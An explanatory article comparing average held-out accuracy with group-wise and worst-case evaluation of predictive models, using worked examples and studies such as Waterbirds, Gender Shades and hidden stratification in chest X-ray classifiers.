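# Worst-case and group-wise evaluation of predictive models compared with average held-out performance

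## What do average, group-wise and worst-case scores each measure?

A predictive model takes a description of a case, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and predicts something its user does not yet know, such as the species of a bird or the chance of a relapse. Developers fit the model to training data, which are cases with known answers, and then score it on test data, which are similar cases kept out of training. The score is usually an average over the test cases, either the share that the model gets right or its mean error. Group-wise evaluation scores each of several groups of cases separately. Worst-case evaluation takes the worst score over a range of groups or conditions. Because these methods measure different things, they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

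Average held-out performance owes some of its standing to DARPA, which funds defence research in the US. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s, after artificial intelligence had fallen short of expectations for years. DARPA gave researchers a specific prediction problem and public training data, then judged them by performance on data they had not seen. Today's leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared test set, grew out of this framework.

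### Risk, and what a held-out average estimates

Write X for the input of a case, Y for its true answer (the label) and f for the model. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each prediction, larger when the prediction is worse. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss when cases come from a stated distribution P:

R(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

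Under 0-1 loss the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. In standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), developers look for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. If they then report an average score, they are evaluating the model with the same kind of measure they used to train it.

An evaluator can't compute the risk exactly, because P covers all the cases that might occur and the test set contains only n of them. The evaluator instead estimates the risk with the average loss over those n cases, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i). According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this estimate is sound when three conditions hold. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out testing on the cases used to train it. The test cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them for the average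 to be close to its expected value.

The held-out average estimates risk only for the distribution that the test cases came from. Suppose a hospital tests a model on its own patients and then passes it to a clinic whose patients are older. The average is still a good estimate of the risk among the hospital's patients, but the clinic needs an estimate for its own. More test cases from the hospital would only make the hospital's estimate more precise. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Cases from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and cases from any other are called out-of-distribution.

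### Splitting the population into groups

A group is a subset of cases that share an attribute, a label or a combination of the two. In the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, there are two kinds of bird (waterbird and landbird) and two kinds of background (water and land), which makes four groups. Sagawa and colleagues treat the training distribution as a mixture of such groups:

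P = Σ p_g P_g

Here p_g is the share of group g in the population, and P_g is the distribution of cases inside that group. To draw a case from P, pick a group with probability p_g and then pick a case from it. If R_g(f) is the model's risk under P_g, the overall risk is

R(f) = Σ p_g R_g(f)

The average score is the mean of the group scores, weighted by each group's share of the test data. A group that makes up 1% of cases can lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets every case in it wrong.

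Group-wise evaluation reports R_g for every group in a table. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) call this "disaggregated evaluation" when the groups are groups of people. They describe the idea as conceptually simple but warn that design choices, such as which groups to report, affect the conclusions.

A table with many rows makes models hard to compare, so evaluators often reduce it to a single number. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two such numbers. Adjusted accuracy is the equal-weight mean over groups, (1/m) Σ Acc_g for m groups. It equals overall accuracy when every group in the test set has the same size, and it equals balanced accuracy when the groups are the classes to be predicted. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, min Acc_g.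 A third summary is the largest gap, the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists a related measure, the ratio of minimum to maximum, among the metrics for unequal performance.

Papers can use "worst group" for different calculations. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses datasets with several attributes of interest. For each attribute, it forms four groups, one for each combination of a yes-or-no attribute and a yes-or-no label. It takes the lowest of the four accuracies, then averages these minima over the attributes. A model could therefore do very badly for one attribute and still get a respectable score, which would not happen if the score were the minimum over all the groups.

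### Two models and three groups

For example, two models tested on the same 10,000 cases (9,000 in group 1, 900 in group 2 and 100 in group 3) might have the following accuracies.

| | Test cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9,000 | 96% | 94% |
| Group 2 | 900 | 90% | 92% |
| Group 3 | 100 | 60% | 85% |
| Average | 10,000 | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Equal-weight mean | | 82.0% | 90.3% |
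| Largest gap | | 36 points | 9 points |
| Worst group | | 60% | 85% |

A wins on the average and B wins on everything else below it. In counts, A makes 490 errors and B makes 627. B makes 180 more errors than A in group 1, 18 fewer in group 2 and 25 fewer in group 3. (The example treats every percentage as exact, although a score from only 100 cases carries a good deal of sampling noise.)

How long does A's lead last if the mix of cases changes? Let q1, q2 and q3 be the shares of the three groups in some future population, and suppose that each model keeps its accuracy within each group. A's lead in average accuracy is then

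2·q1 − 2·q2 − 25·q3 percentage points

With the shares in the test set, this comes to 1.80 − 0.18 − 0.25 = 1.37 points. Over groups 1 and 2 together, which are in a ratio of ten to one, A scores 95.45% and B scores 93.82%, so A leads by 1.64 points. If group 3 grows to a share s while that ratio stays fixed, the models tie when 1.64·(1 − s) = 25·s, which gives s ≈ 0.061. B therefore has the higher average once group 3 exceeds about 6.1% of cases. B can also take the lead while group 3 stays at 1%, if group 2 grows at the expense of group 1 until it exceeds about 43%.

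### Worst-case risk

Worst-case risk extends this exercise from a few chosen mixes to a whole set of them. Choose a family of distributions 𝒬, also called an uncertainty set, which contains every test distribution that the evaluator wants to guard against. The worst-case risk of the model is the highest risk it has under any member:

R_𝒬(f) = sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

(The supremum, sup, is the maximum, or the least upper bound where no maximum exists.) Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place worst-case risk between two older quantities. The first, expected loss under a single known distribution, ignores uncertainty about that distribution. The second, the worst case over individual outcomes, uses no probabilities, and they judge that it can be too conservative for practical work. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), or robust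 training, means fitting a model to minimise worst-case risk, but worst-case risk can also be used to score a model trained in an ordinary way.

Sagawa and colleagues take 𝒬 to be all possible mixtures of the listed groups, which makes the worst-case risk equal to the risk on the worst group. A mixture with weights q_g has risk Σ q_g R_g(f). This weighted mean cannot exceed the largest group risk, and it equals that risk when all the weight is on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest average accuracy that any mix of the groups can produce. For groups 1, 2 and 3, that is 60% for model A and 85% for model B.

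Narrowing the family of distributions changes the worst-case score and sometimes changes which model wins. Suppose the evaluator is sure that group 3 will never exceed 5% of cases and that the other two groups will keep their ratio. A's worst average is then 93.7% and B's is 93.4%, so A wins the worst case too. If the limit is 10%, the figures are 91.9% and 92.9%, and B wins. If 𝒬 contains every distribution, the worst one puts all its weight on a single case that the model gets wrong. Any model with even one mistake then scores 0%, so the score no longer separates good models from bad. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the family of all subpopulations above a chosen size, which leads to a tail average known as conditional value-at-risk.

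The floor also depends on the assumption that the cases inside each group stay as they were. *ProME* (2026) gives the standard description of subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups change at deployment but the distributions within them do not. If the cases in group 3 change, for example because a clinic buys a new scanner, model B's accuracy could fall below 85%.

The other is that the score is a mean over cases, as accuracy is. AUROC, a common measure, is not. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and the two cases may come from different groups. Suppose a model gives every negative a score of 4 and every positive a 5 in one group, and 8 and 9 in another. It ranks cases perfectly within each group. But in an equal mix of the two groups, with as many positives as negatives in each,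 it wrongly ranks the second group's negatives above the first group's positives, and its AUROC falls to 0.75. A second model with an AUROC of 0.8 on all pairings, within and across groups, would therefore score higher on the mix despite scoring lower in each group.

In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) give a general construction of this kind and look for such reversals in real data. They compared 35 methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty, in all 595 pairs, on four question-answering tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method won on every task but lost on some mixture of them. They also made 18 comparisons between confidence scores for an image classifier. In 15 of these, one score won in all four families of image corruption, and it stayed ahead under every mix of the families. Unlike AUROC,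 accuracy cannot produce these reversals, because a model that is ahead in every group is ahead in every weighted mean of the groups.

### Wald's criterion

The worst-case criterion comes from Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, a paper he published in 1939 defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. As Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, a decision-maker lists the possible states of nature, works out how well each procedure would do on average in each state, and, under the maximin rule, picks the procedure whose worst result is least bad. (Minimax is the same rule stated for losses.) Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *Towards Machine Wald*, describe this as a game against the Universe and trace it to John von Neumann's game theory. Wald used "risk" to mean a procedure's mean loss over the samples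 it might receive, whereas in machine learning the mean is usually over the cases a fixed model might meet. If the states of nature are test distributions, the criterion becomes worst-case risk.

Wald recommended the rule for cases where the decision-maker has no probabilities to attach to the states. The statistician Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and complained that in some problems no amount of relevant evidence would change what it recommends. Manski shares the complaint and prefers minimax regret, under which a choice is judged only by how far its result falls short of the best available in the same state. If A and B are the only models available, A's largest regret is 25 points, when the whole population belongs to group 3, and B's is 2 points, when it all belongs to group 1. Both criteria therefore favor B. They can disagree when one group is hard for every model,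 because the worst case then depends only on that group, even if the models barely differ there.

### What each score assumes about future use

The average suits a user who knows the future mix of cases and has reason to think it is stable. If the mix stays at 90%, 9% and 1%, model A will make 137 fewer errors than B in every 10,000 cases, and a user who minds all errors equally should choose A. The last condition matters because an average lets a gain on some cases offset a loss on others. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) objects that in medicine or driving, a model with a low mean error is still unsafe if its losses have a heavy upper tail.

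The equal-weight mean is the expected score on a population in which every group is equally common. Few populations are like that, so using this mean usually reflects a decision to count the groups equally whatever their size. It still lets a gain in one group offset an equal loss in another. The largest gap between groups is not the expected loss under any distribution, and a developer can shrink it by making the model worse for the best group. A model that scores 60% on all three groups has a gap of zero but is no better than A for any group.

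Reporting the full table requires the fewest assumptions. Readers can apply their own weights to calculate accuracy under any mix of the listed groups, as in the break-even calculations above, and can compute all the other scores from the table and the test shares. The table alone does not determine which model to choose.

The worst-group score has two separate justifications, which support different uses of it. The first is that the evaluator does not know the mix of groups. Kuhn and colleagues connect it with ambiguity aversion, the preference many people show for betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over one whose proportions they do not know. The fact that many people have this preference is weak evidence that an evaluator should share it, but a developer who releases a model to unknown users does face unknown proportions. On this justification, better information should narrow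 the family of mixes considered. A developer who learns that group 3 will stay below 5% has good reason to go back to model A.

The second is an obligation to every group. Li and colleagues apply John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off group fares under it, to the distribution of a model's losses. On this view, group 3's share does not matter. Even if everyone knew that the share would always be exactly 1%, model A would fail 40 of the group's 100 members where model B fails 15, and model A's fewer errors in group 1 would not make up for that.

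## How can a model score well on average and still fail a group?

Model A in the example above, which averages 95.1%, could have got every case in group 3 wrong and still averaged 94.5%. In general, let ε be the average error rate, w the group's share of the cases and e the group's error rate. The average weights each group by its share, and no error rate is negative, so w·e cannot exceed ε. The group's error rate is therefore at most min(1, ε/w). If the average error is 3%, a group with a tenth of the cases can have an error rate of up to 30%, and a model can fail on every case in a group that makes up 3% or less. The average error must be very low to guarantee much about a small group. For example, it must be below 0.1% to guarantee that the error in a group with 1% of the cases is below 10%.

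A group reaches the limit of ε/w only if all the model's errors fall inside it. If errors were spread evenly across the population, every group would have the average error rate, ε. Real models are often closer to the first case than the second, for several reasons.

### Why errors collect in one group

The simplest reason is that the group has few training cases. Standard training minimises the mean loss, and a group with 1% of the training cases has only 1% of the weight in that mean. The model also has few examples from which to learn what the group's members have in common. But a model can do better on a rare group than on a common one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained a neural network to sort X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. Its AUROC was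 0.91 overall, but 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Hardware is easy to see, while the signs of joint disease are subtle, and the dataset's labels marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose that 95% of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A model that uses only the background classifies 95% of the photographs correctly but gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong. These exceptions make up 5% of the photographs and account for all of the model's 5% average error, so its error rate on them is 100%, which is the limit ε/w.

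A model can learn to rely on the background even when the animal's shape is fully informative and no harder to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using tasks built to meet both conditions. In one task, a linear classifier was trained to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, and each image came with an extra two-valued feature that stood in for the background. The digits alone were enough to classify every training case, but the more closely the extra feature matched the label in training, the worse the classifier did on test data where the match was reversed. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to two imbalances that the correlation creates. The first is geometric. A classifier that uses the background for most cases needs only a small correction to fit the few exceptions, while fitting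 every case by shape takes larger weights. The second is statistical. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights, makes the model rely on the background early, because the background is right in most cases, and is then slow to reduce that reliance.

Groups can also differ in their generalisation gap, which is a model's accuracy on its training cases minus its accuracy on new ones. A large network can fit a few dozen unusual photographs by memorising them, but this does not help it classify new ones. In one model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, and by 1.0 point for the largest.

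### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues ran the experiments that made worst-group accuracy a common benchmark score. In each of three datasets, they formed one group for every combination of the label and an attribute they knew was correlated with it. In Waterbirds, the attribute is the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is blond or dark hair and the attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, which consists of pairs of sentences, the label is whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence has a negation word, because the people who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" when they wanted a contradiction.

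The models, a ResNet50 for images and a BERT for text, were standard at the time and are small by today's standards. With standard training they gave these results:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Smallest training group | Waterbirds on land | Blond men | Entailment with negation |
| Its size | 56 of 4,795 | 1,387 of 162,770 | 1,521 of 206,175 |
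| Average test accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Worst-group test accuracy | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |

The CelebA model was less accurate on one group than random guessing would be. In all three datasets, the smallest group has about 1% of the training cases, so the average error alone could not rule out that a model got every case in that group wrong.

Waterbirds averages from two papers are comparable only if both weight the groups in the same way. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, but Sagawa and colleagues split each kind evenly between land and water in the test set, because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few test cases. They then calculated accuracy for each group and averaged the results using the groups' shares of the *training* set. The 97.3% is therefore an estimate for photographs with the training mix, in which waterbirds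 on land make up 1.2%. A plain average over the test photographs would be lower. The 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of the waterbirds in training, so waterbirds make up about 23% of the training set. If they make up the same share of the test set, even the smallest test groups hold about 12% of the photographs, and 60% accuracy on a group of that size takes 4.7 points off the plain average, which could then be no higher than 95.3%.

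A developer who had checked the training data group by group would not have found the problem. Worst-group accuracy on the training cases was at least 99.9% on all three datasets, because the networks were large enough to fit nearly every case, including the exceptions. This also left robust training with almost nothing to do. It minimises the highest group loss on the training data, and that loss was already close to zero. With the usual settings, robust training scored 41.1% on the worst CelebA group, exactly as standard training had, and 66.4% on MultiNLI. (On Waterbirds it scored 76.9%, a gain of 17 points that Sagawa and colleagues pass over when they say that they found no improvement.)

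They then added stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They first raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Separately, they tried early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
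|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | |
| Robust training, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | |
| Standard training, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Robust training, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The regularisation penalty did not help on MultiNLI, and with standard training it lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. A model that cannot fit every case must get some wrong, and the mean loss rises least if those are the exceptions to the pattern. With the strong penalty, standard training got only 35.7% of the worst Waterbirds group right even in the training data. Robust training kept that figure at 97.5%, and most of the gain carried over to new cases. The penalty helped because it made a failure previously seen only on new cases also appear in training, where robust training could act on it.

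Average accuracy gave little indication of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the strong penalty raised standard training's average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered its worst-group accuracy by more than three points. With early stopping, robust training's average accuracy was one to three points lower than standard training's, but its worst-group accuracy was 12 to 79 points higher.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, sampling every group equally often during training. With settings tuned for the worst group, worst-group accuracy reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, far above standard training. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of standard training. Correcting for group size was not enough there because the groups also differ in how hard they are to fit.

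### Gender Shades

In Waterbirds the researchers created the correlation themselves, so the result shows that this kind of failure is possible and says little about how common it is. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, looked for it in products on sale. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing collections of test faces were mostly of lighter-skinned people. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. In the spring of 2017 the three products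 had these error rates:

| | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the benchmark and accounted for between 61% and 72% of each system's errors. Averages would have hidden more of this on IJB-A, an older benchmark with a different mix of people. If each group's error rate stayed the same, the average error rates with that mix would be about 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. Splitting the faces by only one attribute would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ got 16.5% of darker-skinned people wrong, but its error rate was 34.5% for the women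 in that group and 0.7% for the men.

Photo quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and showed people of both skin types. Microsoft's software made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The cause is unknown because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in that data.

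Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces, so their gains alone would lower the overall error by 3.8 to 6.5 points, which is probably most of the overall improvement. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women and 8.7% and 6.6% overall. The contrast with the three audited companies suggests that the audit prompted their improvements, although nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017. The second test also used the same portraits as the first, so it cannot show how the new versions did on other photographs.

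According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM has since stopped making facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification from faces. Official tests cover a different task, matching two photographs of the same person.

### Hidden stratification

Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, who knew which groups they wanted to compare, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied groups that nobody had labelled. A diagnosis such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and carry different risks, but a dataset may give them all the same label. A model can then fail on one type while its score for the whole class stays high, a problem the researchers call hidden stratification.

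One example is a network that finds hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. It detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type, which showed that the network had detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of the cervical ones (those through the neck of the thigh bone). By these rates, about 7 of the 12 or so missed fractures were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of all the fractures in the test set.

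A more worrying example concerns pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain to let the air out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the cases it missed showed no drain. A clustering method, which doesn't need a radiologist to spot the pattern first, also partly separated the cases with drains from those without. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflects patients with drains, who made up 80% of the positive cases and are already diagnosed and being treated. The patients without drains are the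 ones a detector could help, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same pattern in a second large collection, CheXpert. The drains may also explain why earlier work found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) confirmed this difference on CheXpert with drains distributed as they naturally occur (p < 0.001), but found no significant difference once the men and women in the data had drains equally often (p > 0.1). This suggests that developers relying on scores by sex would have blamed the wrong cause, although a non-significant result does not prove that the gap is zero.

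Checking performance by group does not always reveal a serious failure. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah et al., 2023) examined a commercial chest X-ray product that detects catheters and tubes and judges whether they are in the right place. Several of the researchers worked for the vendor. The product detected the devices with an AUROC above 0.99. Its judgements of position had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 for the three main kinds of device and 0.79 to 1.00 for the subtypes. Among the central venous catheters, it did worst on the thin ones that doctors insert through the arm, which are harder to see and end up in more varied places. Some subtypes had as few as 37 cases, so the study could easily have missed a moderate weakness in one of them.

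### Large pretrained models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a large and varied collection of data. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models depend less on the quirks of any one dataset. They took eight foundation models, six of them medical, kept each one fixed, and trained a simple classifier on its output using 4,758 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. AUROCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. They then looked separately at small pneumothoraces with and without a chest tube, and concluded that the models were using the tube as a shortcut.

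A model could score well on this dataset by detecting the tube alone. A tube was present in 1,753 of the 2,379 X-rays with a pneumothorax and in 266 of the 2,379 without one. A rule that reports a pneumothorax whenever there is a tube would be right in 81% of cases, with an AUROC of 0.81, but would miss all 626 pneumothoraces without a tube. Small pneumothoraces without a tube make up only 138 of the images, or 2.9%. Tubes were slightly more common among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces (77%) than among the largest (71%), so they don't seem to merely mark the larger, easier cases.

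In this experiment the classifier on top could have learned the shortcut from the 4,758 X-rays, even if the foundation model beneath it was sound. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* by testing six models already trained to match X-rays with text, without training a new classifier. They measured whether each image was closer to a phrase naming the disease or to one meaning that the X-ray was normal. Five of the six models still ranked pneumothorax cases better when the patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-recall score that adjusts for how rare the disease is. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUROC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, which is worse than guessing, so its lack of a gap does not show that it is robust.

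Sourget and colleagues also found gaps between patients of different ages. The gaps by sex and race were generally smaller, although there were too few Asian patients with each disease to say much about them. The models in both studies are specialised image systems, much smaller than the leading general-purpose models of 2026. In medical imaging, at least, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats hidden stratification as an open problem, partly because the groups that matter to doctors often do not match the attributes developers have on record.

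## Which distributions should the worst case range over?

A worst-case score is a model's highest risk over a family of distributions 𝒬, so it doesn't reflect shifts outside 𝒬. For example, a hospital that records its patients' age and sex can score a pneumothorax detector by age and by sex, but it can't score the detector on patients without chest drains until somebody labels the drains. Widening 𝒬 can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it, because the maximum covers more distributions. An evaluator can therefore make the score more cautious by widening 𝒬, but it is harder to decide which shifts belong in it.

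### Mixtures of listed groups

The simplest family, which Sagawa and colleagues use, contains every mixture of the listed groups. Its worst-case risk is max R_g(f), the risk on the worst group, because a weighted mean can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

An evaluator can also cap the weight of every group. The earlier example of models A and B capped only group 3's share. If no group can exceed ten times its present share (90%, 9% and 1% of cases for groups 1, 2 and 3), the worst mix is 90% group 2 and 10% group 3. On that mix, A's error rate is 13.0% and B's is 8.7%.

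This family leaves out unlisted groups and any change inside a group. Jo, Kim and Chae argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) that changes inside a group matter most for rare groups, because a few dozen training cases may not represent the group they came from. They made new versions of standard benchmarks in which the cases of a minority group differ between training and test. Some versions only split the existing data differently, but the performance of methods built to protect the worst group still fell sharply. Their own family allows any mix of the groups and lets each group's distribution move by a distance of up to ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training cases in the group, so small groups can move further than large ones.

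### Subpopulations of a minimum size

Li and colleagues do without a list. The evaluator picks attributes Z, such as age and race, and a minimum size α. The family then contains every subpopulation over Z that makes up at least a fraction α of the population. Formally, a distribution Q of Z belongs to the family if the population's distribution P of Z can be written as

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, for some a ≥ α and some distribution Q′

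Z can include continuous attributes, and the subpopulations can be any combination of values, including combinations that nobody would think to list.

The worst case over this infinite family has a simple form. Let μ(z) be the conditional risk, the model's expected loss among cases with Z = z, and let r(z) = Q(z)/P(z) be the factor by which Q raises or lowers the weight of those cases. If P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, then aQ can't exceed P anywhere, so r(z) ≤ 1/a ≤ 1/α. Conversely, if r(z) never exceeds 1/α, then (P − αQ)/(1 − α) is a valid distribution that can serve as Q′. The family therefore consists of exactly those reweightings of Z that multiply no value's weight by more than 1/α. The worst of them maximises

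E_P[r(Z) μ(Z)], subject to 0 ≤ r(Z) ≤ 1/α and E_P[r(Z)] = 1

The worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of the values of Z with the highest conditional risk μ(Z) by 1/α, continuing down the ranking until those values make up a fraction α of the original population. Their total probability is then 1, so every other value gets none. The worst-case risk is therefore the mean of μ(Z) over the worst α fraction of the population, which is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of μ(Z).

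The same quantity has a second formula that is easier to compute with. For any number η and any allowed r,

E_P[r μ] = η + E_P[r (μ − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E_P[(μ − η)₊]

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal when r is the worst reweighting and η is the conditional risk at the cut-off. CVaR is therefore the minimum of the right-hand side over η.

For example, suppose Z divides a population into ten strata of equal size with mean losses of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45.

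| Minimum size α | Strata in the worst subpopulation | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | All ten | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Hardest five | 0.172 |
| 0.3 | Hardest three | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | Hardest two | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | Hardest one | 0.45 |

The second formula gives the same answers. For α = 0.2 the cut-off is η = 0.20, only the hardest stratum lies above it, and 0.20 + (1/0.2) × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.325. If the highest acceptable loss is 0.25, the model passes for every subpopulation of 30% or more. Below 30%, at least one subpopulation fails. (In practice nobody observes μ directly, so an evaluator has to estimate it from the losses of individual cases.)

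Li and colleagues suggest taking α from a group the evaluator already cares about. Their example is predicting the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such racial group. They used the whole patient record as Z and compared four kinds of model. At this α, the worst-case squared error was up to six times the average.

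The choice of Z matters as much as the choice of α. Adding attributes to Z can raise the score but never lower it, because every reweighting of the old attributes is still available. The most cautious choice is Z = (X, Y), which allows subpopulations that depend on the true answer. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, consider this version often too conservative, because it can single out cases that had a high loss by chance. Suppose that every patient has a 10% risk of a disease and the record gives no clue about who will get it. The most accurate prediction is "healthy" for everybody, with an error rate of 10%. With Z = X, every subpopulation has that error rate. With Z = (X, Y) and α = 0.1, the worst subpopulation is the patients who turn out to be ill, and the error rate is 100%, even though no model could have identified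 them in advance.

A family defined over Z changes how common each value of Z is but assumes that the loss given Z stays the same, which is a stronger assumption when Z is coarser. If Z is a patient's age, the score covers only changes in the distribution of ages. Even Z = X may be too coarse. Duchi and colleagues give the example of using the type of crime to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Income and neighbourhood also affect reoffending and differ between racial groups. Two groups with the same mix of crimes can therefore have different reoffending rates, and the model can have different losses on them, which a worst case over types of crime would not capture.

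### Balls around the data distribution

Another approach is to pick a distance between distributions and include everything within a fixed radius of P. Many of these distances are f-divergences, which measure how unevenly Q reweights P:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r)], where r = dQ/dP

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(r) = r log r, and the Pearson divergence uses f(r) = (r − 1)². The worst-case risk for the Pearson divergence is easy to work out. Write σ for the standard deviation of the loss under P. Since r has mean 1, the risk under Q exceeds the average by E_P[(r − 1)(ℓ − E_P[ℓ])]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √δ·σ when the radius is δ. The bound is exact when r − 1 is proportional to ℓ − E_P[ℓ], provided that this makes no weight negative. The score is then

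average loss + √δ × standard deviation of the loss

so it penalises a model whose losses vary widely between cases.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat a wider range of divergences, the Cressie–Read family, which has a parameter k. For k > 1 the worst-case risk is

min over η of { η + c · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^κ])^(1/κ) }, where κ = k/(k − 1)

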